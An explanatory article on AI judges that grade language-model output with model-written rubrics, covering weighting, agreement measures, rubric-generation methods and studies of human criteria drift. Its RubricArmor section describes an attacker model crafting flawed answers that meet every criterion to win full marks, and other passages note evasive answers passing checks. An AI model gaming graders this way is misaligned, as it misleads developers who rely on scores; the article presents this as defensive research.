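# AI Evaluators That Write Their Own Grading Criteria

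## What is a self-written rubric, and how is work graded with one?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Rubrics come from education. A teacher marking essays might check each one for a clear thesis and correct grammar, and count the thesis double. In the past few years, AI developers have adopted rubrics to grade the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of that output has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no simple program can determine whether a letter to a customer is good.

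People are slow and expensive graders, so developers often have another language model, called a judge, do the grading. Increasingly, they also have a model, called the generator, write the rubric, which is then called a self-written or generated rubric. One model may do both jobs. The generator usually writes a new rubric for each case, and a training run can involve thousands of cases, so it is quite possible that no one reads most of the criteria. This raises the questions of whose values the criteria reflect and whether the generator would write the same criteria again.

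Each entry in a rubric is a criterion, a single requirement that a grader can check. Many rubrics give each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it counts towards the final score. Some papers use the word "rubric" for a single criterion, including *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI research assistants on questions from daily life and work.

### Kinds of rubric

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four features of a rubric. Its criteria are explicit, clearly structured, and divided into independent units, and a second grader could check each one again. In real rubrics, the criteria are only roughly independent. For example, an apology adds words, so a criterion that rewards apologising conflicts slightly with one that rewards brevity.

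Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the work. A holistic grade is one overall mark, such as 7 out of 10. An analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples for AI coding agents, uses a typical analytic rubric. The model GPT-4o scores the record of each attempt from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, including whether the agent planned before it acted, and the attempt's score is the mean of the four. The finest division is a checklist of yes/no questions, which Chen and colleagues call atomic.

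Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of grading, argue that judging each criterion separately reduces the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. Separate verdicts also show developers which criteria a judge applies unreliably and what went wrong with a piece of work. However, somebody must decide beforehand which criteria to include and how much weight to give each one.

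The way a judge combines the criteria matters even when their wording stays the same. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, compares two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward. In the first, the judge scored each criterion separately and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. By step 200 of training, the model under the first method met 89.6% of the positive criteria, against 72.9% under the second, but its answers had grown to about twice the length. The developers tentatively suggest that a judge's overall impression stops improving at some point, while a sum keeps rising with each further criterion met. The comparison did not test whether the criteria themselves were good.

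A rubric can serve many cases or only one. In *PReMISE*, a study from Amazon, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) examine reusable rubrics. The best-known examples are the "constitutions" and model specifications that AI companies publish to set out how their models should behave. A rubric for a single case can be much more specific and name the exact fact that a good answer must contain. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution as a probability distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the case, and a case-specific rubric as one draw from that distribution, updated once the case is known. The generator could therefore have written many other rubrics for the same case. Most of the case-specific methods in their survey use a single rubric and do not estimate how much the alternatives would have differed.

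### Writing the criteria, then applying them

Grading with a generated rubric takes two stages. In the first, the generator receives the case, instructions on what a criterion should look like, and sometimes extra material. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models on questions that have no checkable answer, gives the generator the question together with a stronger and a weaker answer. The instructions require each criterion to test a single indivisible aspect. Each criterion must also contain every detail needed for grading, so the judge does not have to rely on its own knowledge.

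In the second stage, the judge receives the case, the work and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Many systems give the judge one criterion at a time. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a personal computer, the judge reviews the complete record of an attempt, including every screenshot, once for each criterion.

The generator can write a rubric that omits something important or includes a requirement no customer cares about, and the judge can misread a sensible criterion when grading. Rerunning the judge with the same rubric tests only the judge.

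The verdicts then go into a weighted average:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is the verdict on it, 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. An unmet criterion adds nothing to the numerator, but its weight still counts in the denominator, so the score runs from 0 to 1. *LifeSearch* uses this formula with weights that human annotators assigned. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, uses it with finer verdicts. Its judge gives each criterion a whole-number mark from 0 to 4, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1.

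### An example: refusing a refund

Suppose a shop wants to grade letters that refuse a customer a refund, and a generator has produced four criteria. Letter A states the decision and gives a reason, but it is long and does not apologise. Letter B is short and apologetic, but it does not explain the refusal.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the decision | 3 | met | met |
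| Gives a reason | 2 | met | not met |
| Apologises | 1 | not met | met |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | **5/7** | **5/7** |

The letters tie. If the weight of the apology is raised from 1 to 2, the weights add up to 8, letter A still scores 5, and letter B scores 6, so B wins. The letters, the criteria and the judge's verdicts are all the same as before. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the winner, and with a generated rubric that is usually a model.

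Two less visible settings can have a similar effect on scores. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for faults, which reduce the numerator but not the denominator. If the criterion "blames the customer" were added to the original weights at −2, a letter that had earned 5/7 but blames the customer would fall to 3/7. They also let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Suppose letter B gives its reasons in an attachment that the judge cannot open. B scores 5/5 if the system skips the criterion about reasons, but 5/7 if the system counts it as zero.

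### Where rubrics are in use

The most familiar use of rubrics is in benchmarks. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes two, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which grade answers in realistic health conversations. People supply the standards for these rubrics, which are based on feedback from more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for OpenAI. Benchmarks also differ in how they use the verdicts. *MyPCBench* reports the weighted score alongside a "perfect rate", the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion. Both refund letters fail by that stricter measure.

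Developers also use rubrics to filter training data, which means choosing the examples another model will learn to imitate. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a system for evaluating AI agents step by step, a generator writes criteria for each task and a grader scores how the agent carried it out. An attempt enters the training set only if its final result is correct and its average score for the process is at least 0.65. With a cut-off like this, a small change in a criterion's weight can decide whether an example is kept. Both refund letters would pass at 0.65 with the original weights, since 5/7 is about 0.71. With the heavier apology, letter A drops to 0.625 and is excluded. *Interlock* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks on their own successful attempts, is stricter and keeps an attempt only if it passes all required criteria.

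The third use is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained (the policy) produces attempts and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Conventionally, the scores come from a reward model, a separate network that learns from human ratings to output a single number. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has replaced the reward model with rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to check. The policy also acts as the judge, and it trains in both roles at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a more conventional setup for 5,600 tasks that call for office-style documents. A dedicated judge inspects the submitted files against each task's criteria and returns a graded reward.

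In *K2-Horizon*, the policy learns from how each attempt's reward compares with those of other attempts at the same task. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation (the typical distance of a reward from that mean), and discards any group whose rewards are all equal. If the two refund letters formed a group, they would tie under the original weights, and the policy would learn nothing from them. With more weight on the apology, letter A would get −1 and letter B +1, which strongly favours the letter that gives no reason. Real groups are larger (32 attempts for these tasks), so any one pair has less effect, but changing the weights still shifts the whole ranking.

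### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of decisions on which two graders reach the same verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same 931 criteria, all written by human experts, to reports from three AI research systems. The two models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because graders also agree by luck. If two judges each passed 90% of letters at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two judges described earlier had a kappa of 0.53. Chance alone would have given them about 54% agreement,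 and their actual agreement was roughly halfway between that and 100%. On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle any number of graders, missing data and ordered scales. Roy and colleagues computed it for three judge models that applied reusable rubrics from six sources. The highest alpha for any source was 0.58.

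A rank correlation is the natural choice when the order of the candidates matters more than their exact marks, as it often does. Spearman's coefficient compares the positions that two graders assign to each item. Kendall's takes the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). If two graders rank four letters identically except that they swap the last two, Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 and Kendall's is 0.67, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

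Rank correlations are blind to leniency. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored too generously by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and yet its Spearman correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. (A language model had produced those reference labels, so this is largely agreement between models.)

Researchers express the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, a figure known as Cohen's d, because the same gap counts as larger when scores vary less from case to case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Google's research system averaged 0.692 and OpenAI's averaged 0.620, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations.

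### Reliability and validity

A grading method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. Comparing judges with one another, or one judge with itself on another day, tests only reliability. Comparing judges with human experts also gives some evidence of validity, provided the experts are right.

When a model generates the rubric, reliability depends on both the judge and the generator. Running the judge again on the four refund criteria shows whether its verdicts stay the same. Running the generator again shows whether the new rubric still includes the apology, and at what weight. A system may do very well on the first test and badly on the second. If the generator gives the apology a weight of 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the letters tie on Monday and B wins on Tuesday, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

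Passing both tests doesn't show that the criteria are good. Any competent judge can count to 150, so agreement on the length criterion should be close to perfect, but that agreement doesn't show whether short letters serve customers better. Rao and Callison-Burch say of their own framework that "consistency cannot establish construct validity". Roy and colleagues give another customer-service example, in which a shop's policy allows 30 days for returning electronics but a fluent answer tells the customer 60. Under a vague rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply, a judge may give that answer a high score. If three judges all do so, they agree perfectly even though the answer gives the wrong deadline.

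## How does a model arrive at criteria for a new case?

The practical argument for writing new criteria for each case is that a rubric meant to fit every reply the shop sends can be so vague that it misses a wrong returns deadline. A criterion written for this question could require the answer to give 30 days. There is also a mathematical argument, which Chen and colleagues cite in their survey as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex standards of quality.

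### The theorem against fixed criteria

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any finite list of fixed criteria, there is some possible standard of quality, or "true reward", that has no correlation with any weighted sum of those criteria. By that standard, the rubric predicts quality no better than giving every answer the same mark would.

Suppose a shop sends four equally common types of refusal letter: short or long, with or without an apology. Customers like short letters that apologise and long ones that explain the decision without apologising. They find long apologies grovelling and short refusals without an apology rude. Half of the letters with an apology are good, and so are half of those without one, so the shop can't predict a letter's quality from whether it apologises. The same is true of length. A rubric with the criteria "apologises" and "is short"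 therefore has zero correlation with what customers want, whatever weights the shop chooses.

The general proof treats each criterion as a vector. After subtracting the averages, the covariance of two quantities plays the role of the dot product, and zero covariance means that two vectors are perpendicular. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. The space of all possible ways to score answers has far more, so it contains some non-constant reward R that is perpendicular to every criterion. For any weights α₁ to αₙ,

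Cov(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ) = α₁Cov(R, c₁) + … + αₙCov(R, cₙ) = 0

The best available prediction is then the average of R, and the expected squared error is the whole variance of R.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof constructs a standard that the rubric misses, and that standard may not be one that anyone holds. The proof also covers only weighted sums, and a judge that considered length and apology together could predict the customers' taste perfectly. Most importantly, a generated rubric is also a finite list, so once the generator has written it, the same theorem applies to it and the possible answers to that one request. New criteria help only if they reflect what people want, and Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that a system that searches through enough features will find such criteria. Their other main theorem is that a list of relevant criteria predicts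 quality better than an equally long list with some irrelevant ones. This is unsurprising, and it assumes that the generator can tell which criteria are relevant.

In experiments on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the same model wrote the criteria and applied them. On the hard chat questions, GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer 85.7% of the time with its own criteria, compared with 65.6% with a prompt that lists fixed qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and 62.8% with a plain prompt. GPT-4, however, did slightly worse with its own criteria (78.0%) than with the fixed list (79.9%) or the plain prompt (80.2%). On safety and reasoning questions, generated criteria did best for all four models tested. Generated criteria therefore often help, but not always, and a lot depends on how the model arrives at them.

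### Asking for criteria directly

The simplest method is to give a model the request and ask it for a checklist. TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, uses this method. According to Chen and colleagues, it extracts a flat list of yes/no requirements from the user's instructions. The criteria come from the wording of the request and, for anything the request doesn't specify, from the model's own standard for a good answer.

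Some evidence suggests that model-written criteria help most when the request spells out what it wants, as one would expect. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge working alone with the same judge using a rubric written by GPT-4.1-mini. With the rubric, average accuracy over ten test sets rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. The largest gain was on requests with precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

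An open-ended request gives the generator much less information to base criteria on. Developers can supply extra material, as RubricRAG does by retrieving rubrics for similar requests. Most of the newer methods instead show the generator some answers.

### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

*OpenRubrics* uses pairs of answers to find qualities that the request does not mention. The method has four steps:

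1. A model receives a request, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and the label that says which is which. It writes "hard rules" for what the request demands explicitly and "principles" for the less obvious qualities that separate the two answers.
2. The same model judges the pair again with the new rubric. If it picks the rejected answer, the developers discard the rubric.
3. The developers train a small model on the surviving rubrics, so that it learns to write similar ones.
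4. In use, this generator sees only the request. A second trained model compares the answers.

The standard therefore comes from the preference labels, which people do not always provide. For the science and medical requests, the labels came from two reward models that ranked the answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the underlying models and data. Their trained generator and judge averaged 70.1% on the same ten test sets, compared with 57.7% when the untrained base model filled both roles. Because they trained both the generator and the judge, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better criteria.

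*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a second contrast method, from a different team. It starts with a separate report on each answer. A model chooses the dimensions that matter for the request, such as factual accuracy, and backs each finding with a quotation from the request and one from the answer. A larger model then compares the two reports and writes a short rubric that explains why one answer won. The developers filter the rubrics much as in *OpenRubrics* and train a rubric generator on about 3,000 examples.

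With these rubrics, an untrained judge averaged 85.8% over three benchmarks. It averaged 79.0% when the generator had learned from rubrics written in one step, without the separate reports, and 76.4% with no rubric. Both generators used the same base model and training set-up, so the gap between 79.0% and 85.8% mostly reflects how the criteria were produced. Shortening the rubrics may also have little effect on accuracy. When the team randomly deleted up to three criteria per rubric from existing training data and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

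Contrasting two answers can produce criteria that separate them but don't matter. In the refund example, suppose a customer prefers letter A because it explains the refusal. "Gives a reason" is then the right criterion, but "does not apologise" and "runs to more than 150 words" separate the letters just as well. The consistency filter would keep any of the three, since each leads the judge to choose A, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which difference determined the customer's preference.

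In one example that *CDRRM* presents as a success, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The preferred answer is one complete paragraph, and the rejected answer is a long report with headings that breaks off in mid-sentence. The generator wrote two hard rules: the summary must be complete, and it must not contain headings or bullet points that the user did not request. The first rule is sensible, but the second turns a feature of the rejected answer into a prohibition, although the user said nothing about headings and plenty of good executive summaries have them. Neither rule requires the description of the company to be true.

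Comparing two answers also misses whatever they have in common. If both refund letters quote the wrong deadline, the comparison gives the generator no reason to write a criterion about deadlines. Another of the team's examples asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language. The one-step rubric required the answer to call it primarily a front-end language and to mention Node.js, the software that lets it run on servers. Both answers did so, and the judge wrongly chose the longer one, which was cut off. The contrast rubric required a complete answer with a clear conclusion about the language's dual use, and the judge chose correctly. The contrast rubric is better for picking between these two answers, but I expect the one-step rubric to be more useful for grading a third answer that gets the details wrong.

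The same problem can arise with a single reference answer. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared answers with an expert's reference answer and turned each flaw into a criterion. The resulting criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, even where other answers would have been just as good.

### Training the generator by reinforcement learning

A generator that learns from stored rubrics can only imitate them. With reinforcement learning, the generator writes its own rubrics and the training procedure rewards those that work. DeepSeek's judge, DeepSeek-GRM, learns this way through a procedure called self-principled critique tuning. For each request and set of answers, the model writes principles, uses them to critique the answers, and gives scores. Training rewards the model when the right answer scores highest.

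The query-specific rubric generator QSRG separates writing the rubric from judging the answers. Tkachenko and colleagues describe a reward that combines agreement with human preferences, a valid format and another model's assessment of the rubric. Because the standard again comes mostly from preference labels, a rubric can still earn a reward when it leads to the right answer for the wrong reason. Training over many requests should weed out accidental criteria, but not those that match a consistent preference among raters, such as for long answers.

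*CDRRM* reports that DeepSeek-GRM averaged 79.0% on the three benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for the contrast method. The two systems differ in too many ways for this result to show which kind of training is better. Some developers train the generator together with the policy, so the criteria change during training.

### Drafting, testing and repairing

*Rubricon* needs no preference labels and no trained generator. It starts with five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and assumes that the strong model's answers are usually better. It then proceeds as follows:

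1. **Draft.** The generator writes five rubrics independently. It sees the request, the strong model's answers and any reference material.
2. **Select.** A judge applies every criterion to all eight answers. The "strong–weak edge" of a criterion is the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do. If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones pass, the edge is 0.5. The system keeps the rubric with the highest average edge.
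3. **Add.** The system takes useful criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers everything in the request. It also has a model write deliberately poor answers, and answers designed to meet every criterion. A reviewer who sees only the request and the answer (also a model) lists what is wrong or missing, and the generator turns any new points into criteria.
4. **Prune.** The system removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, which weak answers meet noticeably more often than strong ones. It also removes those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

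The last two steps can be repeated, and the main results come from two rounds. To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight new answers per task twice, once with the generated rubric and once with a rubric written by human experts. Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, which is still a fairly loose match. The best rival, a method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones, averaged 0.393. On two of the benchmarks, the generator also had help from expert-written reasoning or example answers.

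Selecting the best of the five drafts raised the score only slightly, from an average of 0.359 to 0.364. Most of the first round's gain came from the deliberately flawed and rubric-following answers, which raised the score to 0.395, and from pruning, which raised it to 0.408. Pooling all five drafts gave 0.402, but with about 103 criteria per task instead of 32.

Pruning can remove criteria that would be useful in training, and these averages may not show the loss. In one health example, a user reports that a friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. Pruning raised the correlation with the physicians' ranking from 0.42 to 0.93, but it also removed a criterion against advice that could increase the danger, because an evasive answer would meet it too. Such a criterion does little to rank answers from careful models, but in training it could be the one that penalises a dangerous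 answer.

*Rubricon* produced better training results than its closest rival. The team trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on health questions, one with each method's rubrics, and graded their answers to new questions using physicians' criteria. The *Rubricon* copy scored 0.739 and the other 0.708, and it stayed ahead when two other judges regraded the answers. But when predicting which of two answers people preferred, *Rubricon* was right 59.8% of the time and the best rival 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

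*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that is designed to find and fix loopholes in rubrics. It starts with a rubric written from the request alone. An attacker model then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error that a rubric checking only the capital would miss. The attack counts if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

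On nine sets of answer pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for direct prompting, 71.0% for TICK and 74.0% for the next-best method. All these methods used the same generator and judge, so the differences come from how they write the criteria. The attacks seem to matter, because accuracy was only 72.8% when the system wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric. In training, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

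However, such attacks can find only the defects that the Gemini model recognises, because the same model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects and approves the repairs. *Rubricon* has a related weakness, because a trait more common in the strong model's answers than in the weak model's gets a positive edge whether or not it makes answers better.

### One request, five methods

Suppose the shop asks for a letter refusing a refund. The criteria below are invented examples of what the method could produce.

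| Method | What the generator works from | Possible criterion | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The request | States the decision | The request and the model's own idea of a good letter |
| Contrast | The request and letters A and B, with B preferred | Stays under 150 words | Whoever labelled the pair |
| Reinforcement learning | The request, after training on preferences | Apologises | The raters behind the training data |
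| *Rubricon* | The request and letters from a strong and a weak model | Explains how to appeal | The gap between the two models, and a model's review |
| RubricArmor | The request and letters that exploit the rubric | Names the refund condition that the customer did not meet | A model's view of what counts as a defect |

The last criterion could arise because "gives a reason" is too loose, since a letter containing only "this is against our policy" would pass. Letter B fails this stricter criterion but passes the one on length, while letter A fails on length but may well pass the stricter one. The choice of method can therefore decide which letter wins, and the shop influences that choice of winner only through the request, labels or reference material it provides.

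## Do people keep to the same criteria while they grade?

The labels and reference material that guide a rubric generator usually come from people, and researchers often test generated rubrics against human ones. Both practices assume that people know their criteria before they grade and don't change them as they go. Several studies suggest this is only partly true.

### The EvalGen study

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and watched nine developers who had already built software on language models use it for up to 40 minutes each. In the task they gave the developers, a model had read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people or other entities from each tweet, with a sentence about each entity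 and no hashtags.

EvalGen can suggest criteria, accept the developer's own, or have the developer grade some outputs first. Once the developer has edited the list, GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to a judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those grades, then reports how many bad outputs the checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

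Two of the nine developers started by grading outputs. The other seven started with criteria, nearly always the tool's suggestions, so the study mostly shows people revising a model's draft. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two developers had a criterion that every entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another developer noticed that some outputs repeated "#Nike" while others used "Nike", began to wonder what the rule against hashtags was supposed to forbid, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

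Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. The team doubts that more time would solve the problem, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings did not settle.

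The catch-22 is plausible, but the paper also concludes that nobody can completely determine the criteria before grading, and a study of nine people is weak evidence for such a general claim. Most of them were working on a task they had been given minutes earlier. Someone who has answered customer complaints for ten years may have much firmer criteria for a refund letter. The study also had no comparison group, and the grades are an imperfect guide to what people thought, since one developer twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

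A separate test suggests that it is worth involving people in choosing criteria, even if they change their criteria while grading. For product descriptions, four checks based on criteria the researchers had chosen caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical conversations, the two methods tied. The researchers had also graded the outputs themselves, which may have favoured their own criteria.

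### What later studies found

Some later work starts from criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs because users discover their criteria by reading those outputs. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 practitioners refined criteria for a judge, and 37% of their changes made a criterion more specific. One participant replaced a general demand for an "inclusive" email with advice to use words like "festive". The experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) also made their criteria more descriptive when they reviewed a draft rubric. These studies confirm that people revise their criteria, but they don't show that the revised criteria are better.

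*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) comes closer to testing that. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for three requests in their field. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their lists. Participants wrote about as many criteria after reading the answers as before, but the content changed. At first, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they wrote an average of 4.2 after reading the answers. The average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Five language models did the same task, and a later section compares the groups.

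Some of the new criteria responded to real failures. After an answer recommended diets that could be harmful, one dietitian added that a good answer should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Others just described features of the answers, such as one requiring a bulleted list of foods. The paper discusses whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, where the criteria fit the particular answers too closely. The study design can't show which, because nobody wrote a second list without seeing any answers, and some of the changes may just have been second thoughts.

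This affects any comparison between generated and human rubrics. The dietitian would have supplied one reference rubric before reading the answers and a rather different one half an hour later. The same generator could match the first rubric but not the second.

Over two rounds of assessing chatbot answers, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In one case, they rewarded length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy.

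The largest of these studies held the criteria fixed and tested how people applied them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on eight dimensions and on overall quality. Each person saw one idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that it would return. The intraclass correlation between the two overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The second rating was on average 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang, Wang and Chen also detected no change in how much each dimension counted towards the overall score.

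People gave the same idea different marks on different days, with no clear common direction, which looks more like inconsistency than drift, despite the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings, and its newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. They report that this gain disappeared after they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. However, the corrected estimate of −0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a gain of 0.29.

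### Criteria that favour a preferred candidate

People may also change their criteria because they already know which candidate they want to win. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) ran three experiments on hiring. In one, participants assessed male and female applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others with more formal education. Participants tended to treat a credential as more important when a man had it. They could favor men by redefining what the job required, without misjudging anyone's qualifications. When participants committed to criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

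These experiments show how rationalisation can work, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) treats motivated discrimination as one of four competing theories of hiring decisions that need testing on new data. Another of the four is that participants work out what the study is about and respond accordingly.

Tierney and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) on the criteria people use to judge scientific evidence. The participants expected to have children and planned to use day care, though they believed home care was better. After reading about studies that used different methods and reached opposite conclusions, they tended to prefer whichever method had produced the result favouring day care. A shop manager who likes letter B could likewise decide, after reading both refund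 letters, that brevity matters most.

### A threshold that moves

A grader with no favourite can keep the wording of a criterion and still apply it differently over time. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the purple-to-blue range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called purple. A group that saw a constant mix did not change.

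Of their seven studies, the one closest to grading asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the borderline ones. Students who saw a stable mix did not begin to reject more of them.

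In the experiments with dots, the effect appeared even when students knew that blue would become rarer, and even when the researchers told them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The money seems to have helped a little, since the estimated effect was smaller with the bonus than with no instruction. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect.

Feedback can reverse the direction of this shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the task online and analysed data from 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every dot and once without. As blue dots became rarer, people widened the category "blue" when they had no feedback and narrowed it when they did. The proposed explanation is that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate,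 while people with feedback notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, and become cautious.

Graders of open-ended work rarely get immediate feedback, so widening criteria seem the more likely problem for them. Suppose a developer improves a letter-writing system so that rude letters fall from half of its output to one in twenty. Graders may then start to call brisk letters rude, and their scores would understate the improvement. However, none of these experiments tested people who grade AI output.

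### Telling the explanations apart

The proper-noun criterion in EvalGen shows how hard it is to tell from the outside why a standard moved. The two developers may have learned that their original rule was too strict. They may have liked some of the outputs and relaxed the rule to let them through. Or they may have seen so many violations that minor ones stopped looking bad, which is the effect that Levari and colleagues found when they made blue dots more common. A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

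| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Whether graders have seen a new kind of failure | Those who have seen it add a criterion, and their rubric better predicts an independent measure, such as customer complaints about other letters |
| Rationalisation | Which letter the graders want to win, with the texts unchanged | The criteria change to suit the favourite |
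| Moving threshold | The share of bad letters in the batch | The same borderline letters get different verdicts under the same written criteria |

Each test needs a comparison group that grades the same letters twice with nothing changed. Otherwise, the ordinary inconsistency that Zhang and colleagues measured could be mistaken for any of the three.

### Setting criteria before or after seeing the work

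Fixing the criteria in advance guards well against rationalisation, because the manager who prefers letter B can no longer give brevity more weight after reading it. But the rubric then covers only the failures somebody foresaw. A letter that promises store credit the shop does not offer can meet all four criteria in the refund example and get full marks.

The shop can solve that problem by revising the criteria after reading the letters and adding a rule against false promises. But the manager can also add a rule that happens to help letter B, and both rules will look like lessons learned from experience. Revision also leaves earlier grades out of date. Shankar and colleagues compare it to teaching, where instructors update a rubric as they discover common errors and then have to regrade the earlier papers.

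Combining revision with a frozen rubric usually works better than either alone. Graders can read a pilot batch, revise the rubric freely, and then freeze it before they grade a fresh batch without knowing which system wrote which letter. One EvalGen participant suggested a similar first step, in which the tool would make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. If a serious new failure turns up later, graders can add a criterion in the next version of the rubric and regrade everything with that version. When to freeze the rubric also depends on the purpose of the grading. A developer who is still looking for faults can revise often, while a company choosing between two suppliers has more reason to freeze the rubric early.

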